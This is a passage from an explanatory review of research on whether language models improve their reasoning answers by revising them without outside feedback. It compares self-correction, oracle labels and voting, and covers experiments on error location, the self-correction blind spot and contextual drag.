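Blind ratings from people outside the refinement loop are good evidence of what readers prefer. In the essay experiment, each grader also saw only one version from a chain of revisions, so graders could not reward visible effort or changes that merely followed advice. Even then, a rating can reflect only the faults that the rater can notice.

Xu and colleagues' translation experiment illustrates this limit. Over ten rounds, an automatic measure of fluency rose for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, but accuracy did not. The sentence about the diabetic rats is grammatical English, and a reader without the Yoruba original or a reference translation would have no reason to mark it down. Similarly, if a model polishes a report and introduces a false figure, raters who judge only the writing may prefer the new version, so someone also has to check the facts against a source.

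Asking a model to reconsider its rating may not help either. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, people and models judged films in a task based on IMDb ratings, then tried again. The people's performance improved by 17.8% on average, while every model in the main experiment got worse, by 5.1% to 29.2%.

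## Accuracy tests on reasoning without outside feedback

When questions have known answers, a program can mark the first and revised answers against the same key, which removes the concern about biased raters. Huang and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. In earlier tests, a prompting method called RCI had gained about 7% on GSM8K and 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and Reflexion had done well on HotpotQA. But both methods used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues reran the tests with and without that help.

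### The 2023 experiment

A fixed sequence of prompts had the model solve the problem, review its answer and write feedback, then answer again with the feedback in view. In a second round, the model repeated the review and answered once more. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered all 1,319 GSM8K questions, 1,221 from CommonSenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA. It had to answer the HotpotQA questions from memory. To save money, the other models answered random samples of 200 questions from each of GSM8K and CommonSenseQA.

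| Model | Test | First answer | One round | Two rounds | With an oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
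| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | Not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | Not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | Not tested |

With an oracle label, every score rose. Without one, no score was higher after two rounds than before.

In two examples, GPT-3.5 changed a correct answer to a wrong one after reviewing it. The first problem was to find how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. The model correctly calculated $2.50 a day, or $75 in total. In its review, it calculated that a pack of four lasts two days, which again gives $2.50 a day, but then it multiplied by 15 instead of 30 and changed its answer to $37.50. In the second example, the model correctly answered that a thrust with a sharp fencing sword would cause a puncture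 wound. It then changed its answer to "competition" on the grounds that fencing swords are usually blunt, even though the one in the question was sharp.

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of the GSM8K questions, and its changes more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. The results on CommonSenseQA were much worse. Its wrong options are usually somewhat related to the question, so a model can easily generate a reason to switch to one. The instruction in the review prompt to "find problems with your answer" also encouraged switching, because it presupposes that there are problems.

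The losses vary widely in size, and the smallest are weak evidence of harm. GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell by 13 questions out of 200 over two rounds. Only nine of its first answers were wrong, so at most it fixed nine and spoiled 22. Even a split that uneven or more would occur only about 3% of the time if fixing and spoiling were equally likely. Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on GPT-4 Turbo. With the one that simply asked it to verify its answer and explain, it got one fewer question right on each test after two rounds, which is evidence of neither harm nor benefit. Llama 2 lost 25.5 points on GSM8K even with a neutral prompt that said the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", so leading prompts can't explain all the damage.

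### What an oracle label adds

A program that checks each answer against an oracle label, the known correct answer, stops revising as soon as the model is right. The resulting scores therefore include the wrong answers the model fixes but not the correct answers it would have changed to wrong ones.

Random guessing would also raise scores under these rules. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a guesser who knows the first answer is wrong has a one in four chance of picking the right one and, if that guess is wrong, a one in three chance with the next. Two such guesses would fix half of the wrong answers on average. This would raise GPT-3.5's initial score to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% the model reached, and GPT-4's to 91%, well above the model's 85.5%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the guesser knows the earlier choice was wrong, whereas the model was only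 asked to review its answer and could repeat it.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* removed that disadvantage by telling five models whether their answers were right or wrong. On the test, MalAlgoQA, a model chooses which of four explanations best fits a given answer to a maths question. Random guessing among the three remaining options would fix 33.3% of wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, while GPT-4o did about the same as chance at 33.4%. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large fixed only about 17%. All five kept at least 97% of their right answers, so much of the label's benefit for the weaker models came from not changing those answers.

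### More samples for the same cost

Revising an answer takes more computation than giving a single answer. A simpler way to use the extra computation is self-consistency, which means voting among independent answers. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, a majority of three independent answers will be right 65% of the time, and a majority of nine will be right 73% of the time.

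Huang and colleagues applied this test to multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the whole GSM8K test set. A single answer from the model, without debate, was right 76.7% of the time.

| Answers generated | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Not applicable | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 (one round) | 85.3 |
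| 9 | 83.0 (two rounds) | 88.2 |

Debate beat a single answer by more than six points, but a second round of debate added nothing, while three more independent samples added 2.9 points. Reporting only the comparison with a single answer would have made debate look like a success. Huang and colleagues argue that debate works mainly as an indirect form of voting.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared self-refinement without outside feedback to voting over independent answers. It tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. For every question, Mirzaei generated 16 independent answers and used subsets of them to work out how accurate voting would be at any budget. The paper then compared each method's accuracy with that of voting at the same number of generated tokens, including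 those in critiques and reflections.

None of the seven methods was reliably better than voting. In all 18 comparisons that involved a model inspecting its own output, the method did worse than voting. Ten of these differences were individually statistically reliable when Mirzaei corrected for testing several methods, and only two remained so under the strictest correction, so the evidence comes mostly from the consistent direction of the differences.

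One comparison isolates the effect of self-assessment. The model generated eight answers, then either picked the best one itself or had a program choose the most common one (voting). With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, voting scored 8.0 points higher on one test and 11.3 on the other. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be chance. Methods that rewrite answers did not catch up in the same way. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that had to retry still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting.

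The forced version was needed because standard Reflexion never retried on the smallest model. The model labeled all its answers correct, so the method amounted to a single attempt, and it compared well with voting because it used so little compute. Comparing scores before and after would have shown no harm, but would not have revealed that the loop never ran.

These models are small, but the result also holds for larger ones that reason at length before answering. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent answers with chains of up to eight answers, in which a first attempt is followed by revisions. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 and smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1. With the same number of answers, voting on independent ones was more accurate than the chains on AIME 2025,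 a set of 30 competition problems, although the gap was smaller for Gemini. On that test, the instruction "Please re-answer" also worked better than asking the model to find problems and fix them.

The main evidence on the other side comes from a study that combines the two approaches. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) generated eight answers to each question, put each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then took a vote. On 500 competition problems, this was more accurate than a vote over eight unrefined answers for all four models tested. The gain was 2.6 percentage points for a model specialised in mathematics, about 6.5 points for two general models with 8 billion parameters, and 28.6 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which rose from 29.4% to 58.0%.

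However, refining eight answers this way takes 104 model calls, while the plain vote takes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the two using equal compute, but argue that more samples would bring diminishing returns, since 32 attempts at a problem from AIME 2024 contained only about 2.5 distinct lines of reasoning on average. This is reasonable but indirect evidence that 104 samples would not be much better than eight.

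Their control also suggests that critique contributed little to the gain. When they removed the critique step and kept the rest, Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6%, so critique accounted for only 2.4 of the 28.6 points. The remaining gain came from repeated rewriting. Some of it may have come from completing or tidying a small model's poor answers.

### Faults in the evidence before 2024

Kamoi and colleagues checked whether the studies published up to May 2024 supported their claims. Many of the studies treated three different questions as one, and each question needs its own experiment:

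- To learn whether a model can improve its best first answer unaided, researchers must give it no new information and must write the first prompt as carefully as the later ones.
- To learn whether it can do so with outside information, they must let the first answer use that information too, wherever possible.
- To learn whether self-correction is better than other methods, they must compare it with strong alternatives at a similar cost. A weak first answer does not matter here, because only the final result counts.

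Kamoi and colleagues' survey found two main faults in the positive results on unaided correction. RCI and the question-answering part of Reflexion used oracle labels, and other studies started from poor first answers. Constitutional AI did not ask the model to avoid harmful content until the revision step. Some of Self-Refine's first prompts contained worked examples that did not match the task and showed the wrong target. After excluding these studies, the survey found no major work in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks.

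They did identify exceptions. In some tasks, the answer splits into parts that are easier to check than to produce. In Chain-of-Verification, for example, a model lists politicians born in New York and then checks each name with a separate question. In other tasks, the answer as a whole is easy to check. In the Game of 24, finding a way to combine four numbers to make 24 can take many attempts, but checking a proposed solution takes a few seconds of arithmetic.

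Kamoi and colleagues conclude from this that the bottleneck is generating feedback. Models can usually fix an error that someone else points out, but finding errors is easier than avoiding them only for certain tasks. They also say that studies reporting negative results should use strong correction prompts. Huang and colleagues partly met this standard by trying three prompts on two of their models, but none of the prompts gave detailed instructions for checking a solution.

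### Twenty-nine open-weight models

In September 2026, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* reported a much broader test. Besides GSM8K, it used BoolQ, where the model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause, where the model decides whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Not every model was tested on every dataset, so the results covered 82 combinations of model and dataset.

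| Test | Combinations | Accuracy fell | No change | Accuracy rose | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 0 | 8 | −0.6 points |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 2 | 16 | +0.1 points |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 3 | 14 | +0.1 points |

Accuracy fell in slightly less than half of the cases. The typical change was tiny, but a few were huge. The extreme losses are hard to attribute to bad judgement. Devstral 2, a coding model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, where random guessing would score about 50%. The scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong, so many of the model's revisions may have been marked wrong because of their format.

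Some of the largest gains are equally doubtful. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7%. But three other models started at exactly 84.77%, which suggests that they gave the same answer to nearly every question and that this answer is correct that often. The revision prompt instructed models to correct their answer if the premise did not justify it, which could easily push a model towards "no". Qwen3-Coder may have improved by giving the most common correct answer more often, without reasoning any better about causes.

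The GSM8K gains of the five models derived from DeepSeek-R1 look more credible. Their initial accuracy ranged from 55% to 89%, and it rose by 1.6 to 6.5 percentage points. The 14-billion-parameter version corrected 130 wrong answers and changed 44 right answers to wrong ones, a split far too uneven to be due to chance.

The wording of the revision prompt also affected accuracy. In a separate experiment, 11 models revised the same first answers to BoolQ under five instructions, ranging from strongly encouraging them to keep the answer to strongly encouraging them to change it. Average accuracy fell under all five, and it fell least with a neutral request to double-check. Instructions to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

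The study's gates decided whether to revise from signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer and whether that answer was in the right format. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0% by allowing 276 corrections and only 106 harmful changes. In other cases, the gates blocked useful revisions, as on Corr2Cause, where Qwen3-Coder stayed at 56.1%. The program also tried to choose the best policy for each combination in advance, either never revising, always revising or using the gate, but the result was still worse than the first answers in ten of the 82 cases.

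The author acknowledges several limits. The study tested only open-weight models with at most 123 billion parameters, and no commercial frontier models. Prompts, token limits and scoring rules differed between combinations. Complete records of individual answers survive for only two of the 82 results. The author calls the gate results exploratory, having been unable to confirm that all the gates were tested on questions separate from those used to build them. In the main results, Llama 3.1 70B went from 35.5% to 36.1% on GSM8K, but in an earlier diagnostic run on the same test it fell from 35.5% to 8.3%, which shows how much the protocol can matter.

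The study's counts are therefore good evidence that results vary widely, and poor evidence about the exact effect on any one model.

### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the benefit of self-correction depends on the task. Its clearest case is SAT, the Boolean satisfiability problem, in which the model receives a logical formula and must assign true or false to each variable so that the whole formula is true. Finding such an assignment can be extremely hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. The paper also uses BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge.

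| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The Gemini Pro row uses Gemini 3 Pro Preview for SAT and BBEH, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE.

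On SAT, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. This is hard to reconcile with a general argument in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that a model can't reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer, because the answer contains no new information. The argument is flawed because a reasoning problem usually contains all the information needed to solve it, and the model lacks enough computation to extract the answer. A person who guesses that 8,051 is 83 times 97 can confirm it by multiplying, without learning anything from outside. Revision gives the model another chance to do this kind of computation, and it helps when the model can carry out the check reliably.

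Within BBEH, too, revision helped more on tasks that are easy to check. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each sub-task on how verifiable its answers were and how much reasoning it needed. The average gain had a correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning. Sub-tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films, showed little or no gain.

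The score gains on HLE overstate how well the models corrected their answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. Its score rose only because it had so few right answers to begin with. This looks more like guessing again than correcting errors. Across all questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 1.2 points.

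Models can also replace good answers needlessly when they revise work on a task with no clear right answer. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to lead a teammate to certain words. When revising, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89, while the other four models improved.

Stav and colleagues compared revised answers only with first answers, so their results do not show that revision is the best use of two or three model calls. Plain voting would not work well on SAT problems, which can have several correct solutions, but a model could generate several candidates and check each one. The study also used a single round and no random sampling, and more rounds might give different results.

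### What remains of the claim

The claim that models cannot self-correct reasoning is false if taken literally. Even GPT-3.5 fixed some of its mistakes in the original experiment, including a party-budget problem where it had applied the same 25% reduction in guests twice. Self-correction can also raise average accuracy on SAT, on several tasks in BBEH, and, for some models, on ordinary mathematics. Lee and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers on AIME 2024 over several turns but gained only 0.8 points on their own, harder benchmark.

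Asking a model to reconsider a reasoning answer, with no new information and no easy way to check it, does not reliably make the answer more accurate. This finding holds across a wide range of models and tests. Self-Refine produced almost no gain in mathematics, and the 29-model study found a typical change near zero. Sampling several independent answers is usually a better use of the same computation, but the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where voting is easy because answers can be compared exactly.

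Revision does not always make answers worse. The large losses reported in 2023 came from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while stronger models tend to change little in either direction. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.78% to 96.36%, and GPT-5.2 from 84.21% to 83.14%. In Liu and Meng's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points. A model that is already right most of the time has few errors to fix and many correct answers to spoil, so a small loss doesn't mean that it is bad at finding errors.

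These tests do not cover the frontier models of late 2026. The data science projects by GPT-6 Sol are more recent and more encouraging, but other models graded them without an answer key. A newer model might check its reasoning much more reliably. It might also do so before giving its first answer, in which case a separate revision would add less.

### What before-and-after accuracy cannot explain

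Experiments on self-correction need a control in which the model answers again from scratch, because a change in accuracy, even with counts of fixed and spoiled answers, does not distinguish correction from a second attempt. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and someone asks all 100 again without showing it the first answers. On average, it will fix 16 of its 20 wrong answers and spoil 16 of its 80 right ones, so its correction rate will be 80% even though it did not review any answers.

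*Reflection or Re-Generation?* included that control, comparing revised answers on MalAlgoQA with fresh ones. For four of the five models, the difference in accuracy was within chance. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the revised answers were slightly worse. The models did show some ability to detect errors, changing wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. Since accuracy hardly changed, they must often have replaced one wrong answer with another. Comparing only accuracy before and after revision would not distinguish this from a model that changed no answers.

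Non-expert human workers who followed the same procedure raised their accuracy on MalAlgoQA from 83% to 88%, so the task left room for improvement. But the second prompt asked models whether they agreed with the earlier answer, which may have encouraged changes. When models were told to revise their film ratings only if they found a specific error, they changed far fewer ratings and lost less accuracy, so the wording of the request caused part of the harm in that test.

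Another possible cause is the way the scoring program reads answers. In one GSM8K run from the 29-model study, the same revised replies from Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.1% when the program kept the old answer wherever the new reply was unclear, and 0% when it scored the new replies directly.

To separate such explanations, researchers have to change one part of the loop and hold the rest fixed. Gu and colleagues did this to find out why chains of revisions did worse than independent answers. Voting across the answers in a chain did not eliminate the difference, so the lack of a vote was not the main reason. They then put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash still solved about 62% of them on a single attempt, so a long prompt was not enough to cause the problem either. When the models could see earlier solutions, however, they reasoned for much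 less time and produced more similar solutions. Gu and colleagues conclude that a lack of exploration is a main cause. The experiment with unrelated code does not show whether mistakes in an earlier draft also mislead the model, because that code was not an attempt at the problem.

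## Controlled experiments on why self-correction fails

Revision may fail for several reasons besides misleading mistakes in an earlier draft. A model might fail to detect an error, or detect it but be unable to fix it. It might check its own text less critically than a user's, or reuse the structure of a wrong draft in the next one. It might also abandon a good answer because the request implies that something is wrong. Researchers have designed experiments to distinguish these causes.

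### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had generated for five tasks, including sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that people swap, and closing brackets in the right order. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in the solutions to four of the tasks, and a program did so for most of the bracket solutions. The annotators had no special expertise, but they almost always agreed.

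Five models then had to give the number of the first wrong step or report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time when it judged each step separately. PaLM 2 reached at most 24.7%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo at most 14.8%. Results also depended heavily on the prompt. When GPT-4 reasoned at length about every step, it scored 90.7% on the swapped objects but only 10.3% on logical deduction. Longer checking made models more likely to report an error in a flawless solution, perhaps because every check is another chance of a false alarm. A model that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps will find fault with 40% of flawless ten-step solutions.

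To test whether PaLM 2 could fix errors, a program cut off each solution just before the marked location of its first wrong step. PaLM 2 had up to eight tries to generate a different step, then continued the solution to the end. As a control, the program also cut solutions at random places.

| Task | Wrong answers made right, true location | Wrong answers made right, random location | Right answers made wrong, true location | Right answers made wrong, random location |
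|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Giving the models the true location of the error raised their correction rate to between 1.7 and 3.5 times that of the control. Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is finding errors, not fixing them.

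The paper's title overstates what the models did, because they were never told about an error. PaLM 2 received only the steps before the first mistake in its solution and continued from there, which takes the same abilities as writing a first answer. Even with this help, it failed to correct most of the wrong answers. Some right answers also became wrong, because a solution can contain a faulty step and still end correctly. At the rates measured for swapped objects, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. A model that starts at about 87% would stay there, though this figure is rough because the rate at which right answers became wrong comes from only 45 answers.

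Tyen and colleagues found that an imperfect error locator can still be useful. When they simulated locators of different quality, correction fixed more answers than it broke on most tasks once the locator was right 60 to 70% of the time. A small model they trained to find errors did better than a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy ranged from only 6% to 38%.

### Do location hints help or hurt?

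Li reports a seemingly opposite result. Three models tried to locate the errors in their own solutions to harder GSM8K problems, then retried the problems with those locations as hints. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correction rate fell from 26.8% without a hint to 15.5% with one, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li writes that hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek corrected 8 of its 30 errors with hints and 5 without, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

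Li's experiment differs from Tyen and colleagues' in two ways. The hints came from the models themselves, and Li did not compare them with the true error locations, so many may have pointed to the wrong step. The models also still had the whole faulty solution in context, whereas Tyen and colleagues removed the wrong step and everything after it. Either difference could explain the harm, and Li's design can't separate their effects.

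In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) also let models locate their own errors, but deleted the text from the suspected error onwards. The model generated its reasoning one complete step at a time, and a program numbered the steps. If the answer was wrong, the model named the first faulty step, and the program had it continue from the step before. In a comparison condition, the model wrote an ordinary continuous solution and had to quote the faulty passage.

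The experiment covered eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and six benchmarks in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. Oracle labels were used to identify which answers needed correction. When the reasoning was written in numbered steps, the models cut it early enough to remove the first error about 60 to 80% of the time, compared with 30 to 45% for continuous text. They were two to four times as likely to succeed when continuing from an error-free opening as from one that still contained a mistake. The whole method raised accuracy by 20 to 40%, although part of that gain came from writing the first answer step by step.

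A model could score well on this measure by always marking the first step as the error, since cutting everything leaves no errors. The larger models did not do this, and their choices clustered around the reference location. The reference is less certain than human annotation. It came from Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, which all chose the same step in only 51% of cases. When their choices differed, Samanta and colleagues used the earliest one.

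The three studies are therefore compatible. An accurate error location helps if a program uses it to delete the error, but a model's own guess about the location can hurt if the faulty solution stays in view. Giving models the true location while leaving the faulty solution in place would show how much of the harm in Li's study came from inaccurate hints.

Models also have to recognise that an answer is wrong before they look for the faulty step. Without an oracle label, models that checked their answers once in the step-by-step method spoiled 10.9% of their right answers and fixed only 6.2% of their wrong ones. When they checked nine times and acted only if they reported an error every time, the figures fell to 6.0% and 3.5%. Over several rounds, models became worse at recognising that an answer was already correct. Samanta and colleagues got a small net gain by adding an acceptance rule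 that restored the first answer if the model could not locate the error it had reported, or if the loop ran out of rounds.

Recognising an error doesn't predict fixing it. In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo identified 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku identified 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, so it must often have reached the right answer by solving the problem again without reporting a mistake. The recognition rates cover only wrong solutions, so a model that rejected every solution would have scored 100%.

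### The self-correction blind spot

A model might be able to find an error but not look for it in its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, and the model replied. In the other, the user's message contained only the question, and Tsui inserted the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. If a model corrects the error only in the first condition, lack of knowledge can't explain its failure in the second.

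Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportion by which accuracy falls when the error moves into the model's reply:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, corrected 99.7% of very simple errors in a user's message, such as a wrong answer to 1 + 1, but only 42.7% of the same errors in its own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 57% on those questions, and it averaged 41.4% across all three sets of questions.

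The main experiment used 14 open models that had no special training in long reasoning, or had their reasoning mode turned off. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy, including when the program added "Wait" after the error.

| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
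| 1,313 GSM8K problems with inserted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder problems with errors from real model solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

That one word reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could evidently correct most of these errors once prompted to reconsider.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example answers for ordinary chat models, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a change of course. In two collections generated by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning-model examples cut its blind spot by 76%. On the GSM8K problems, its accuracy on errors in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while its accuracy on errors in a user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The blind spot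 is calculated from the ratio of these two accuracies, so the fall in the second also reduced it, but most of the reduction came from the model correcting more of its own errors.

Tsui also changed the model's internal state without changing the text. This involved measuring the average difference between the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading) in the two conditions, then subtracting it while the model processed an error in its own reply. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the model's representation of who is speaking affects correction. The word "Wait" barely moved the activations in the same direction, so it probably works in a different way.

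However, the experiment doesn't show that models are lenient towards text they wrote, because the program inserted the errors and the tested model had written neither version. The two conditions also differ in what the model has to do next. After a complete answer in its own reply, the model will most likely stop, but after a user's message it has to respond. Tsui's design can't separate these effects, so Tsui limits the claim to conversational role.

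A refinement loop like Self-Refine sends the draft back in a new prompt that calls for a response, which is closer to the condition in which the models did well. The blind spot may therefore be a better explanation for why a model fails to correct itself halfway through an answer than for why a separate round of revision fails.

Moving a model's genuine errors into a user's message also helped much less. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the set of questions. The remaining errors might have been beyond the models' ability to correct.

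### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to explain the effect by how errors spread as a model generates text. They describe the model's internal state at step $t$ as a list of numbers, $h_t$. A matrix $J_t$ gives the effect of a small disturbance in one state on the next, and the product of these matrices gives its effect over $T$ steps:

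$$F_T = J_T \cdots J_2 J_1$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ of $F_T$, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue, determines whether a disturbance eventually grows or dies out when the matrix acts on it repeatedly. In a simplified example, a disturbance that grows by 10% at each step is 2.6 times as large after ten steps, while one that shrinks by 10% falls to about a third of its original size. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a blind spot exists exactly when $\rho \geq 1$, because the error then grows until the model's later predictions agree with it.

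The reported spectral radii are 1.22 and 1.31 for two ordinary chat models with blind spots above 60%, and 0.74 and 0.81 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%. This pattern fits the theory, but the two pairs of models also differ in many other ways.

The proof has a serious gap. It treats an error in a user's message as fixed text and an error in the model's own output as a disturbance to its internal state, but in Tsui's experiment both errors were the same fixed text.

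The explanation of "Wait" has a similar problem. According to the theory, a word triggers correction if its effect on the internal state, measured from 0 to 1, exceeds

$$\kappa^* = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative, so any word would pass it. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in that range, which is where they say the blind spot occurs. To account for Tsui's result, they set $\rho$ to 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. Their derivation also requires the word's effect to be below the threshold, then reverses the inequality without a valid reason. The theory does not yet explain why the blind spot exists or why "Wait" reduces it.

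### Contextual drag

A wrong draft can also mislead a model that knows the draft is wrong. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem either alone or with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics, two sets of general and scientific questions, a code-reasoning test and the Game of 24. The wrong solutions were real attempts by strong open models, on questions that those models answered correctly only some of the time.

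The table gives accuracy on 21 problems from the 2025 HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |

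Most open models lost 10 to 20 points on the mathematics tasks. Being larger did little to prevent the drop. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 58.2% to 35.7% with one wrong draft, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 47.0% to 16.9%. There were a few exceptions, such as two of the smallest models, which did slightly better on the 2024 HMMT problems with a wrong draft than without one.

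Cheng and colleagues also compared the structure of answers in the Game of 24, because lower accuracy doesn't show that the models repeated the draft's errors. Each answer forms a tree, with the four given numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other.

Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the wrong draft is (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), which makes 25. Changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign gives 24, so this correct answer is at a distance of one from the draft. Another correct answer, 3 × (6 + 4 − 2), is much further away. The distance therefore measures only the draft's influence, not the answer's quality, since an answer close to a wrong draft can still be right. Models wrote answers clearly closer to a wrong draft when they could see it than when they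 couldn't, so the drafts influenced the new solutions even though the models were instructed to check them first.

In another version, the prompt stated that the draft was wrong and warned the model not to copy it. Accuracy still fell substantially on every task except MMLU-Redux, which tests knowledge more than reasoning. In the Game of 24, the new answers still resembled the draft, so failing to recognise a wrong draft can't be the whole cause.

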